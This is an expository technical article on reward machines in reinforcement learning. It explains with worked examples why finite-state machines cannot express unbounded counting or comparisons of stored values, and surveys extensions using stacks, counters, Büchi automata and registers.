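# What finite-state reward machines cannot express: counting, parametrised conditions and the proposed extensions

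## How a reward machine turns a history into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a larger total. A programmer has to write the function that produces the reward, and a reward machine is one way to write it. It is a finite-state automaton that reads the events in the agent's history, changes state as they happen, and determines the reward. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea, and *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) refined the definition and added further learning methods. Both papers start by observing that somebody programs the reward function anyway, so there is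 little reason to hide its structure from the agent.

### Rewards that depend on the past

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), with a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. A reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step. The agent's policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. The agent learns by looking for the policy with the highest expected return.

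A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. In many ordinary tasks, the reward also depends on what happened earlier, which makes it non-Markovian. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to fill a machine with wood and must therefore collect the wood first. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of opening a freezer, taking something out and closing the door. A closed freezer looks much the same whether or not anyone has just opened it, so whether the agent has earned a reward depends on the history.

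Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on how much the state records. A programmer could add a "carrying wood" bit to the state by hand, and the reward would then depend only on the current state. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, call this careful engineering of an extended state space, and the programmer has to redo it for every task. A reward function could instead take the whole history as its input, but nobody could write it out as a table because there is no limit to the number of histories. A reward machine is between these two approaches, keeping a small memory outside the environment and updating it by fixed rules.

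### The machine and its labels

A reward machine does not read raw environment states. It reads events from a fixed list, such as "coffee" or "office", and a labelling function L supplies them: L maps each environment step (s, a, s′) to the set of events that happen on that step. The machine itself consists of

- a finite set of states U, with a start state u₀ and possibly some terminal states that end the episode;
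- a transition function δ, where δ(u, σ) is the next machine state when the machine is in state u and reads the set of events σ;
- a reward output ρ, which fixes what the agent earns.

In the simplest version, ρ returns a number that depends on the machine state and the events. In the general version, it returns a reward function over environment steps, which is needed when part of the reward depends on details that the events leave out. Toro Icarte and colleagues needed the general version for a simulated running robot that received a reward of 1000 for every lap between two points and a small penalty at each step for using large forces at its joints. Definitions differ slightly between papers (the 2018 one puts the output on transitions, the later one on states), but this does not affect what the machines can express.

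The running example in both papers is a small office laid out as a grid. The agent should fetch a coffee and bring it to the office without stepping on any of the decorations. The machine has two working states: u₀, "no coffee yet", and u₁, "has coffee". In u₀ it waits for coffee and then moves to u₁. In u₁ it waits for the office, pays 1 and ends. A broken decoration ends the episode from either state with no reward. Suppose now that the agent wanders into the office before it has found the coffee:

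| Step | Events | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | office | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 4 | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 6 | office | u₁ → end | 1 |

The agent enters the office at step 2 and again at step 6. The environment step may be identical both times, but it earns 0 the first time and 1 the second. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. An agent that skipped the detour and delivered at step 4 would get 0.9³, or about 0.73. Discounting already favours the shorter route, so the machine doesn't need a separate reward for speed.

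A reward machine can only track what the labelling function L outputs. Krug and Neider consider writing L the main practical burden of reward machines, since someone has to do it for every environment and make L general enough to serve many tasks but specific enough for the one at hand. They add that a simple reward machine cannot reward arrival at a particular cell unless L has an event for that cell. Toro Icarte and colleagues also assume that the event detectors never make mistakes. They call this assumption unrealistic for many real problems and leave open what the next machine state should be when a detector might have failed.

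### Which histories the machine can tell apart

The office machine is similar to a deterministic finite automaton, which has the same kind of states and transitions but only accepts or rejects a sequence of symbols. The automaton accepts a sequence if reading it from the start state ends in a state marked as accepting. A set of sequences is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts exactly those sequences.

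Regular expressions describe the same sets in writing. They build patterns out of single symbols with three operations: putting one pattern after another, choosing between patterns (written `|`), and repeating a pattern any number of times, including none (written `*`). Write c for coffee, o for office and n for a step without any event, and take events one at a time. The histories that end in a reward are then the ones that match

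`(n|o)* c (n|c)* o`

The pattern is any amount of wandering, a coffee, more wandering, and then the office. It has no symbol for a broken decoration, so a history that contains one never matches.

Finite automata accept exactly the regular languages, which are those that regular expressions describe, and this textbook theorem determines what reward machines can do. If we make one state of a reward machine the only accepting state and ignore the rewards, we get a finite automaton, so the event sequences that lead to that state form a regular language. Because the machine has finitely many states, it sorts all histories into finitely many regular sets. The histories in each set belong to the same history class, meaning a set of histories after which any given continuation earns the same rewards.

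Conversely, if a rule sets the reward according to which regular expressions in a finite list the history matches, a reward machine can implement it. The machine runs one finite automaton per expression, all in parallel, and its state is the tuple of their current states. There are finitely many such tuples, and each one determines which expressions match and therefore what the reward is.

Reward machines can express sequences, branches and loops. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes a mining task that gives a reward of 1 for bringing gold to market and 1.1 for platinum, provided that the agent has already picked up its equipment. The machine uses one state for "has gold" and another for "has platinum". It needs states for each fact it has to remember, and the designer has to provide them in advance.

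Reward machines cannot express properties of infinite sequences, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out in comparing them with automata that read infinite input. No finite history can confirm or rule out "visit A infinitely often", for example. The running robot's machine has no terminal state and can keep rewarding laps for as long as the robot runs, but each reward depends on a finite history.

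### Making the reward Markovian again

An agent that sees only its position on the grid cannot do the coffee task well. In a corridor between the coffee machine and the office, the right direction depends on whether it already has the coffee. The cure is to show the agent the machine's state as well. The product MDP has pairs (s, u) as its states, one part from the environment and one from the machine, and its transition probabilities are

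p((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment moves at random as before, and the machine follows it deterministically. The reward for a step now depends only on that step and the current pair of environment state and machine state, which makes it Markovian. Any policy over these pairs earns the same expected return in the product MDP as in the original task with the machine attached. Corazza and colleagues describe the machine as holding enough memory to turn a non-Markovian reward into a Markovian one. For rewards written in temporal logic, De Giacomo and colleagues likewise state that every policy for the product has an equivalent history-dependent policy for the original problem, and vice versa.

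Standard algorithms then apply unchanged. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) still justifies reward machines this way, and names Q-learning as one such algorithm. The drawback is a larger state space. Krug and Neider's version of the office has 165 cells, and one of their tasks gives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for visiting three places in order. Four machine states are enough to track progress through that task, so the agent learns over 660 pairs of cell and machine state.

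### Training every machine state from one step

A larger state space normally slows learning, but the agent can recover much of the lost time because it knows the machine. Suppose it takes action a and moves from s to s′. This transition does not depend on the machine's state, so for any other machine state ū the agent can work out, without acting again, which state the machine would have moved to and what reward it would have given. The agent therefore records one experience for every machine state and learns from them all. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines.

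The office example shows why it helps. Q-learning keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return that follows action a in the pair (s, u), and after each step moves it a fraction α of the way towards

reward + γ · (best estimate at the next pair).

At step 2 of the table, the agent enters the office without coffee. Ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP updates only the pair with u₀, where the reward was 0. The counterfactual version also updates the pair with u₁, where the same move would have given a reward of 1 and ended the machine's run. With α = 0.5 and an initial estimate of 0, the estimated value of making that move with coffee rises to 0.5 before the agent has ever carried coffee. The agent therefore already has some information about the way to the office when it first finds coffee.

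Q-learning for reward machines, the method in the 2018 paper, uses the same idea but keeps a separate estimate for each machine state. When both methods store their values in tables, they make identical updates. Both converge to an optimal policy under Q-learning's usual condition that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, because each invented experience is as likely as a real one would have been.

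Counterfactual experiences sometimes improved learning greatly in the experiments. On the running robot's lap task, Toro Icarte and colleagues report about nine laps per episode with counterfactual experiences, while the same algorithm without them found nothing better than a random policy in 30 million steps. On a second robot task, counterfactual experiences helped in some runs and not in others. The machine for that task was a chain of six states that gave a reward only at the far end, and imagining the agent elsewhere in the chain seldom turned up a reward it had not already found. Counterfactual experiences also increase computing time, since each step requires one update per machine state instead of a single update. Learning a single office task took 11.9 seconds with them and 2.5 seconds without. Learning ten tasks at once in a simulated box of moving balls took 23.4 hours with them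 and 3.1 hours without.

### Writing the reward in a formal language

Drawing a state diagram is not always the easiest way to say what one wants. Camacho and colleagues therefore proposed reward machines as a common target, with designers writing in whatever formal language suits them and a program translating the result. They list languages with known translations into finite automata:

- regular expressions;
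- linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), whose formulas combine events with operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually";
- linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which puts regular expressions inside temporal formulas;
- a past-looking temporal logic, with operators such as "since";
- the safe and co-safe fragments of ordinary linear temporal logic, where a finite history is enough to show a violation or a success respectively;
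- subsets of the agent programming language Golog and of TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems.

De Giacomo and colleagues note that LDLf can express everything regular expressions can, while LTLf matches only the star-free ones, which can be written without the repetition operator if negation is allowed. For example, LDLf can express "an even number of coffees so far", and a two-state machine can track it, but no LTLf formula over the same events defines it.

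Camacho and colleagues specify rewards as a list of pairs, each with a reward and a formula. At every step, the agent receives the reward of each formula that its history so far satisfies. They translate each formula into a finite automaton and combine the automata into a reward machine, which runs them side by side and adds up the rewards of those in accepting states. They prove that this machine gives exactly the rewards the list prescribes, and that it has at most m₁ × … × mₙ states if the separate automata have m₁, …, mₙ states respectively.

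The coffee task shows why the formulas must be written carefully. Once the agent has satisfied "Never step on a decoration, and eventually get coffee and after that reach the office", the formula stays true while the agent avoids the decorations, so the scheme would give the reward again at every later step. Camacho and colleagues therefore add a third clause, under which the agent, once it has the coffee, may be in the office only at the final step. The translation is provably correct with or without this clause, but that does not guarantee that the formula expresses what its author meant. Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that reward machines do not in general protect a designer who forgets to penalise some side effect.

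The other difficulty is that an automaton built from a formula in one of the temporal logics can, in the worst case, be doubly exponential in the formula's length n, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Alechina and Logan note in *Lecture 2* that the product MDP grows with it. Camacho and colleagues say that existing translation tools work well in practice, and De Giacomo and colleagues show that merging the automata into one machine and minimising it can sometimes save exponentially many states.

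### The limit that Toro Icarte and colleagues stated

Every language on that list is translated into a finite automaton, so none of them can extend a reward machine beyond regular languages. Toro Icarte and colleagues noted this limit in the first paper. A reward machine can express any Markovian reward function with a single state. It can express a non-Markovian one if a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish all the cases the function depends on. It cannot express any others, and their example is counting how many times a proposition has been true. That example holds only if the count has no upper limit, since four states are enough to distinguish none, one, two and "three or more".

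They wrote that the agent would need an external memory for structure beyond regular languages, and left this to future work. The later paper repeats the point and closes by suggesting a move up the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the power of the grammars that generate them and has regular languages at the bottom. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) identifies another gap besides counting: parametrised conditions, which refer to a value carried by an event instead of a fixed event name. Their machines store such values in variables, and other researchers have added counters or a stack.

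## Why a finite-state machine cannot keep an unbounded count

A reward machine can do some kinds of counting, although Toro Icarte and colleagues gave counting as their example of what it cannot do. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about finite automata, determines which kinds a reward machine can do and gives the exact number of states that a task needs.

### The Myhill–Nerode theorem for rewards

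A history h is a sequence of events, and f(h) is the reward that the agent receives on the last step of h. Two histories u and v are in the same history class if f(uw) = f(vw) for every continuation w of at least one step. In the coffee task, three steps of wandering and two visits to the office are in the same class, because neither history includes a coffee and so the same continuations earn the reward after both. A history that includes a coffee is in a different class, because entering the office next earns 1 after that history and 0 after the other two.

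The original theorem is about languages. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) defines two words as equivalent if exactly the same continuations turn them into words of the language, and states that the language is regular if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent words. The paper also gives a version for Mealy machines, which are finite automata that output a symbol on every transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that reward machines that output plain numbers are Mealy machines, apart from their terminal states. The theorem therefore applies to rewards too, and a finite reward machine exists exactly when there are finitely many history classes.

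Suppose that a machine with k states gives the correct rewards. Two histories that lead to the same state receive the same rewards under every continuation, because the machine stores only its state. Histories therefore fall into at most k classes, where all histories in a class receive the same rewards under every continuation.

Suppose instead we know only that the number of history classes is finite. We can build a machine with one state per class. It starts in the class of the empty history. When it reads σ in the class of u, it moves to the class of uσ and outputs the reward f(uσ). Any history u from the class gives the same result. If u and v are in the same class, then f(uσ) = f(vσ) by definition, and uσ and vσ also share a class, because σ followed by any w is a longer continuation of u and v. This machine outputs the right rewards, and by the first half of the proof no machine with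 fewer states can. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) proves the same minimality result for automata that accept or reject.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) adapts the idea to decision processes, where histories are sequences of environment states. Two histories are then equivalent only if they end in the same environment state, and only continuations that the environment can produce are relevant. Any MDP that reproduces the original rewards must have at least one state for each equivalence class. Considering only possible continuations can greatly reduce the number of classes, and limiting the length of episodes always makes that number finite. The rest of this section assumes that events can occur in any order and in sequences of any length.

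### Equal numbers of A and B

Donnelly and colleagues illustrate the limit with a reward for seeing event A N times and then event B N times, where N can be any positive whole number. For example, A could be picking up a parcel and B delivering one. They state that a reward machine exists for each N but that no single machine works for all N, which follows from the theorem.

Let Aⁱ denote a history of i pickups in a row, with i at least 1. If the agent then continues with Bⁱ, it completes the pattern and earns the reward on the last step, but the same continuation after Aʲ earns nothing on that step when j differs from i. Aⁱ and Aʲ are therefore in different history classes whenever i and j differ. This gives infinitely many classes, so no finite reward machine can implement the reward.

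The pumping argument, which textbooks often use instead, leads to the same conclusion and also shows how a given machine fails. Suppose a machine with k states correctly gives a reward after k pickups followed by k deliveries. During the pickups it passes through k + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so it must visit some state twice. The pickups between those two visits form a loop of length p, where p is at least 1. If the agent makes p extra pickups, the machine goes round the loop once more and finishes the pickups in the same state as before. It then gives the reward after k deliveries, even though p parcels are still undelivered. Every machine with k states therefore either fails to reward the delivery of all k parcels or rewards an incomplete delivery.

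### The machine for a limited count

If N can only run from 1 to some maximum M, there are finitely many history classes. They are as follows, leaving out steps on which neither event happens:

| History so far | Number of classes | What still earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| No events | 1 | Up to M pickups, then as many deliveries |
| i pickups, with i from 1 to M | M | i deliveries, or further pickups first if i is below M |
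| Deliveries have begun and r are outstanding, with r from 1 to M − 1 | M − 1 | Exactly r deliveries |
| Equal numbers: success | 1 | Nothing |
| Any other history: failure | 1 | Nothing |

The machine has 1 + M + (M − 1) + 1 + 1 = 2M + 2 states. For M = 3, the eight states are the start, three for the number of pickups (one, two or three), two for the number of outstanding deliveries (one or two), success, and failure. For M = 100, the machine has 202 states.

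Once deliveries have begun, the machine no longer needs the original number of pickups. AAB and AAABB both leave one delivery outstanding, so they share a state. Two deliveries would complete either AA or AAAB, but these need separate states because another pickup is allowed after AA and is a failure after AAAB.

The total of 2M + 2 counts success and failure as separate states, so that the final state shows how the episode ended. No further reward follows either one, so they belong to the same history class, and a machine that gives the reward on the transition into success could merge them and save one state. No other two states can be merged, so the machine needs a separate state for every number of pickups up to M. If the agent picks up more than M parcels, the machine goes straight to failure.

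### Counts that a finite machine can keep

Many tasks that involve counting do not need the exact number. Commonly, they only need a threshold, like the earlier "three or more". A machine that rewards every visit from the fifth onwards needs five states, the last of them for "four or more" previous visits.

A finite-state machine can also track the remainder of a count after division by a fixed number. To reward every third visit, it needs three states arranged in a cycle, with the reward given on the transition back to the first state. The machine stores only the remainder after division by 3, so it can run forever.

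If a reward depends only on the number of visits to one place, a finite reward machine can express only thresholds, remainders and their combinations. Each visit moves the machine from its current state to one next state. Because there are finitely many states, the machine must eventually return to an earlier one, and from then on it repeats itself. Its diagram is therefore a tail that leads into a loop. For example, "every third visit from the tenth on", which pays on visits 12, 15, 18 and so on, has a tail of nine states and a loop of three. A finite reward machine can implement such a reward exactly when the sequence of rewards for successive visits eventually repeats with a fixed period. It cannot implement a reward for visits 1, 4, 9, 16 and the other square numbers, because the gaps between rewarded visits keep growing. It also cannot implement a reward of n for the nth visit.

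Reward machines can count visits in a limited sense. A machine with a single state can give a reward of 1 for every visit, and with no discounting the agent's return then equals the number of visits. The machine does not need to store this total because no later reward depends on it.

Comparing two counts is harder only when the difference between them can grow without limit. If the agent can carry only one parcel at a time, pickups and deliveries alternate, and two states are enough to track whether the numbers are equal. If it can carry up to c parcels, the machine needs c + 1 states to track how many the agent is carrying. Three states are enough to track whether the numbers of pickups and deliveries leave the same remainder when divided by 3, whatever the order of events, because the machine needs to track only the difference modulo 3. None of these machines can check that the agent has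 delivered every parcel if it can collect any number before the first delivery.

In a task from Donnelly and colleagues, the agent sees A some number of times and then B. It must then go to C if it saw A fewer than M times and to D otherwise. A can happen any number of times, but the task is regular for any fixed M because the machine needs only one state for each count below M and one for all counts of M or more. Its size therefore grows in proportion to M.

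Practical regular expressions have a shorthand for counts with a fixed limit. For example, `(ab){1,100}` matches one to a hundred repetitions of `ab`. Holík, Lengál and colleagues note in *Succinct Determinisation of Counting Automata via Sphere Construction* that this notation makes expressions shorter but still describes only regular languages. They cite limits as high as 10 million in real XML schemas, which specify document formats.

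The number of states can grow much faster than the limit, so a short regular specification can require an impractically large machine. An example from Holík and colleagues is the pattern `.*a.{k}`, where the dot stands for any symbol, which matches sequences in which an a is followed by exactly k more symbols. The smallest deterministic automaton for it has 2ᵏ⁺¹ states, because it must record which of the last k + 1 symbols were a. A reward for having been at the charger exactly nine steps ago has this form with k = 9, so the automaton needs 1,024 states, or half as many if it can give the reward on the transition.

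### Why temporal logic cannot express remainders

De Giacomo and colleagues' example of an even number of coffees shows that linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) is weaker than finite automata. LTLf can express a threshold such as "at least two visits to A" by nesting, as in "eventually A, and after that eventually A again", but it cannot express parity, which is whether a count is even or odd.

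To see why, consider only histories in which A happens at every step, so that they differ in nothing but their length m. For every LTLf formula, there is a length beyond which its truth value stays the same. We can check this by going through the ways of building a formula:

- A formula without temporal operators depends only on the first step, so its value is the same for every m.
- "Not", "and" and "or" give a constant value once the values of their parts are constant.
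- "Next φ" has the value that φ has on a history one step shorter, so it settles one step later than φ.
- For "φ until ψ", take a history long enough for both parts to have settled. If ψ has settled on true, the whole formula is true. If both have settled on false, it is false. If φ has settled on true and ψ on false, the formula has the same value as on a history one step shorter, so it too stays constant from then on.

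"Always" and "eventually" are abbreviations for combinations of these. Whether m is even changes with every step and never becomes constant, so no LTLf formula can express it.

LDLf does not have this gap because it includes regular expressions. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) therefore describes rewards directly as regular functions of the history, without logical formulas. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) uses the minimal automaton for each LDLf formula. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, this automaton has one state for each class of histories that the formula distinguishes.

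### Further up the Chomsky hierarchy

The Chomsky hierarchy places the tasks that finite automata cannot handle on three further levels. Each level includes everything below it:

| Level | Machine that recognises it | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Type 3: regular | Finite automaton | Reward every third visit |
| Type 2: context-free | Finite automaton with a stack | Retrace a path |
| Type 1: context-sensitive | Turing machine that may use only as much tape as its input takes up | Match three counts |
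| Type 0: recursively enumerable | Turing machine | Any pattern that some program can confirm |

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a general computer. A stack is a memory in which the machine can read and remove only the item it added last. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to reward machines so that they can express Type 2 tasks.

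In their maze task, an agent finds a treasure and then has to return to the exit along the same path. It can move up (u), down (d), left (l) and right (r), and the events t and x mark the treasure and the exit. They define the task by a context-free grammar, a list of rules for replacing a symbol regardless of what surrounds it:

S → P x

P → u P d | d P u | l P r | r P l | t

Under the first rule, a successful history is a path P followed by the exit. Each of the first four options in the second rule adds an outward move on the left and its opposite on the right, and the last option puts the treasure in the middle. Starting from S, the rules can give P x, then u P d x, then u r P l d x, and finally u r t l d x. In this history the agent goes up and right to the treasure, then left and down to the exit. The last outward move is the first to be undone, which is the order in which a stack returns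 its items. A run of A's followed by an equal number of B's is also context-free, with the rule S → A S B | A B, but the A's are all alike, so only their number matters.

Retracing a route takes much more memory than the parcel task. Each outward route has a different way back, so finding the treasure and then following that way back earns the reward only after that route. Each route therefore belongs to a separate history class. With four possible moves at each step, there are 1,398,101 routes of up to ten moves. A finite reward machine that accepted all the histories in the grammar for routes up to that length would need at least that many states, compared with 22 for the parcel task with a maximum of ten.

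A context-free grammar cannot express three matching counts. Suppose the agent has to pick up N parcels, then scan N and then deliver N, which gives the pattern AᴺBᴺCᴺ. The pumping argument has a counterpart for context-free languages, in which every long enough sequence contains two pieces (one of them possibly empty) that can be repeated together any number of times without leaving the language. If a piece contained two different events, repeating it would put them out of order. Each piece must therefore consist of a single kind of event, so repeating the two pieces increases at most two of the three counts, and the counts no longer match. A stack can match the scans against the pickups, but doing so empties it, leaving nothing to compare with the deliveries.

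A context-sensitive grammar can produce this pattern because its rules may depend on neighbouring symbols. Unrestricted (Type 0) grammars can produce more patterns still. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) introduces reward machines with counters to cover tasks that such grammars describe.

### Infinite histories

Reward machines also cannot express "visit A infinitely often", but this is a separate limit, and machines that overcome it still cannot keep an unbounded count. The usual tool for such conditions is the Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences. It accepts a sequence if at least one way of reading it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The sets of infinite sequences that Büchi automata recognise are called omega-regular.

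*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) attaches numerical rewards to the transitions of a Büchi automaton. The agent's first priority is to maximise the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often, and its second is to maximise the discounted reward. In the paper's example, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, where a dangling wire blocks the direct path between two of them. The robot can go the long way round or try to fix the wire, but trying to fix it disables the robot with probability 1/5. An ordinary reward machine that rewards each completed round can make the repair worthwhile, because the shorter route earns rewards soon enough to make up for the risk. When the robot must also complete rounds infinitely often with the highest possible probability, it learns to avoid the wire.

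This requirement concerns what happens in the long run, and the automaton can check it with a finite set of states. A finite set of states is not enough to check that counts match. Suppose that a Büchi automaton with n states accepted exactly the sequences in which A happens N times, then B happens N times, and then C happens forever, for every N from 1 upwards. Büchi automata can be nondeterministic, meaning that the same event can lead to several possible next states, so after a given number of As the automaton could be in any of several states. There are only 2ⁿ sets of states, so two different numbers of As, i and j, must lead to the same set.

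After a finite beginning, whether the automaton accepts a sequence depends only on the states it could be in and the events that follow. The beginning contains only finitely many accepting transitions, so they don't affect whether there are infinitely many. Since the automaton accepts i pickups followed by i deliveries and then C forever, it also accepts j pickups followed by i deliveries and then C forever, even though the counts are unequal. This is the earlier proof with 2ⁿ in place of the number of states.

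*Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) extends the reward differently, by letting the agent make promises about its future behaviour in exchange for a better reward. The reward depends on the environment state, the action, the state of an automaton that has read the past, and the state of a second automaton that represents the promise. All four come from finite sets. The agent could promise to deliver exactly three parcels, but it could not have a promise of a different number of deliveries for every possible number of pickups, because the second automaton has only finitely many states.

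## Conditions on the values that events carry

Events such as "coffee" and "office" are names from a fixed list. In many tasks an event also carries a value, such as the address for an order or the distance of a trip. Automata theory calls a sequence of such events a data word. Each position pairs a label from a finite set with a value from a domain D, which may be infinite. *Scoped MSO, Register Automata, and Expressions* (Piórkowski, 2026) gives the example abaab with the values 10, 42, 5, 97 and 42, where both b's carry the same number. *A Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Register Automata and Symbolic Trace Languages* (2020) puts the value in brackets after the label, so an order from address 417 is order(417).

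The memory a parametrised condition needs depends on which values it compares. "The distance is above 5" involves only the current value, so a reward machine can check it even if distances are arbitrary real numbers. "Go back as far as you came" compares the current distance with an earlier one, so no reward machine can check it if infinitely many distances are possible.

### Testing the current value

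A guard is a test on the current event or environment state that decides whether the machine takes a transition. Suppose a machine's guards are "distance above 5" and "distance above 10". They divide distances into three ranges: up to 5, above 5 but not above 10, and above 10. The distances 6.2 and 9.7 both satisfy only the first guard, so they have the same effect in every machine state. If the labelling function outputs "near", "middle" or "far" for these ranges instead of the number, an ordinary reward machine with the same states gives the same rewards.

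This works for any finite set of guards. Each of m guards is either true or false of a given value, so there are at most 2ᵐ combinations, and one event name for each combination is enough. *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (2015) relies on the same fact, that such tests split even an infinite alphabet into finitely many classes. Finite automata with guards of this kind are called symbolic finite automata. *Symbolic Register Automata* (D'Antoni, Ferreira and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a set they can recognise, all lists of integers whose first and last numbers are positive. The automaton only has to remember whether the first number was positive and whether the latest one was.

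A guard may also compare several values, provided that they are all available at the same step. For example, "the battery will not last for the trip home" relates a charge level to a distance, but the machine doesn't have to store either if the current environment state contains both. If the agent is carrying a parcel and the environment state includes the address printed on it, a guard can check whether the agent has reached the right door. The machine needs memory only when a guard depends on a value from an earlier step that is no longer available.

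Even then, the machine may need very little memory. To reward a recharge after any trip of more than 5 kilometres, it stores one bit when the trip ends and can discard the distance. The amount of memory depends on how many different earlier values lead to different later rewards.

### Recalling an earlier value

Let out(d) and back(d) be an outward trip and a return trip of distance d, where D is the set of possible distances. The agent earns 1 if the two distances are equal and nothing otherwise. The continuation back(3) earns the reward after out(3) but not after out(4), so these two histories are in different history classes. The same argument separates any two distances, so each distance in D has its own class. If D is infinite, there are infinitely many classes, and no finite reward machine exists for this task.

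Adding guards, however detailed, does not change this. Because the machine has finitely many states, two outward trips of different distances must still lead to the same state, and the machine then gives the same rewards after both.

Allowing the return distance to be off by up to 1 metre does not help either. After an outward trip of 100.1 metres, a return of 101.05 metres earns the reward, but after an outward trip of 100 metres, the same return does not. Any two different outward distances still need separate states. Rounding both distances to the nearest metre before comparing them does help if trips have a maximum length, because D is then finite.

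If D is finite, a reward machine can store a value by having one state for each possible value. To store k independent values, it needs one state for each combination, or |D|ᵏ states. For example, a courier in a town with 1,000 addresses receives orders from two customers, one after the other and possibly from the same address. The courier must deliver to the first customer and then to the second, and a wrong delivery ends the episode without a reward.

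| Stage | What the machine has to remember | States |
|---|---|---|
| Before any order | Nothing | 1 |
| After one order | The first address | 1,000 |
| After both orders | Both addresses | 1,000,000 |
| After the first delivery | The second address | 1,000 |
| Finished | Nothing | 1 |

The total is 1,002,002 states, nearly all of them for the stage at which both addresses matter. None of the states can be merged, because the continuation deliver(a), deliver(b) earns the reward after order(a) and order(b) but not after any other pair of orders.

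This count applies only if the values are independent. If the second customer always lived next door to the first, on a known side, the machine would need to store only one address. If the courier could deliver in either order, the pairs (a, b) and (b, a) would share a state, which would reduce the count from a million to 500,500.

The size of the machine directly affects learning. If the town is a grid with 1,000 cells, the product MDP has about a billion pairs of cell and machine state, and learning from counterfactual experiences would require about a million updates per step.

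D'Antoni and colleagues give an example from text processing with the same cause. A pattern checks that all products in a list have the same three-character code and the same one-character lot number. They estimate that the smallest symbolic finite automaton for this pattern has more than 100 billion states, because its states must record the characters of the first product until it has read the next one. The estimate is cautious, since they assume an alphabet of at least 2¹⁶ characters, and if each of the four characters could be any of these, there would be 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. An automaton that can store characters needs fewer than 50 states for the same pattern.

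### Automata with registers

Kaminski and Francez (1994), in *Finite-Memory Automata*, introduced the standard model of an automaton that stores values. It has finitely many states and a fixed number of memory cells called registers, each of which can hold one value. Researchers now usually call it a register automaton. Danieli (2025), in *A pumping-like lemma for languages over infinite alphabets*, restates the definition. When an automaton with r registers reads a value, there are three possibilities:

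- the value is one of finitely many constants built into the automaton, which then changes state and leaves the registers alone;
- the value equals the content of register i, and the next state may depend on i;
- the value is neither a constant nor in any register, and the automaton either ignores it or writes it into a register, replacing what was there.

The automaton can do nothing else with a value, such as add to it or check whether it is larger than another. Its configuration consists of its state and the contents of its registers. If D is infinite, there are infinitely many configurations, but a short list of states and transitions describes them all.

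A reward machine also needs a reward on each transition. The rule "deliver to the address that placed the order" takes two states, "waiting" and "pending", and one register. In "waiting", the machine stores the address of the next order and moves to "pending". In "pending", it ignores further orders and compares the address of each delivery with the register. A match gives a reward of 1 and returns the machine to "waiting", while any other delivery gives no reward and leaves the state and register unchanged.

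| Step | Event | State | Register afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order(417) | waiting → pending | 417 | 0 |
| 2 | deliver(82) | pending → pending | 417 | 0 |
| 3 | deliver(417) | pending → waiting | 417 | 1 |
| 4 | order(82) | waiting → pending | 82 | 0 |
| 5 | deliver(417) | pending → pending | 82 | 0 |
| 6 | deliver(82) | pending → waiting | 82 | 1 |

The delivery to 417 earns a reward of 1 at step 3 and nothing at step 5. The machine is in "pending" both times, and only the value in its register differs. A finite reward machine for this task needs 1,001 states if there are 1,000 addresses, and no finite reward machine can express the task if there are infinitely many. The same register machine works in both cases.

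The number of history classes also stays the same, since it depends on the task and not on the machine. A register shortens the specification, but the product MDP has to include the register's content, so with 1,000 addresses the agent still has 1,000 different pending orders to learn about.

Two states are enough because the histories order(417) and order(82) differ only in the name of the address. Any continuation that earns the reward after one history also earns it after the other, once 417 and 82 are swapped throughout. *Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning* (Fiterău-Broștean, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to infer register automata from tests. It treats two histories as equivalent if their continuations match once the registers are suitably renumbered, so there can be finitely many equivalence classes even though there are infinitely many history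 classes.

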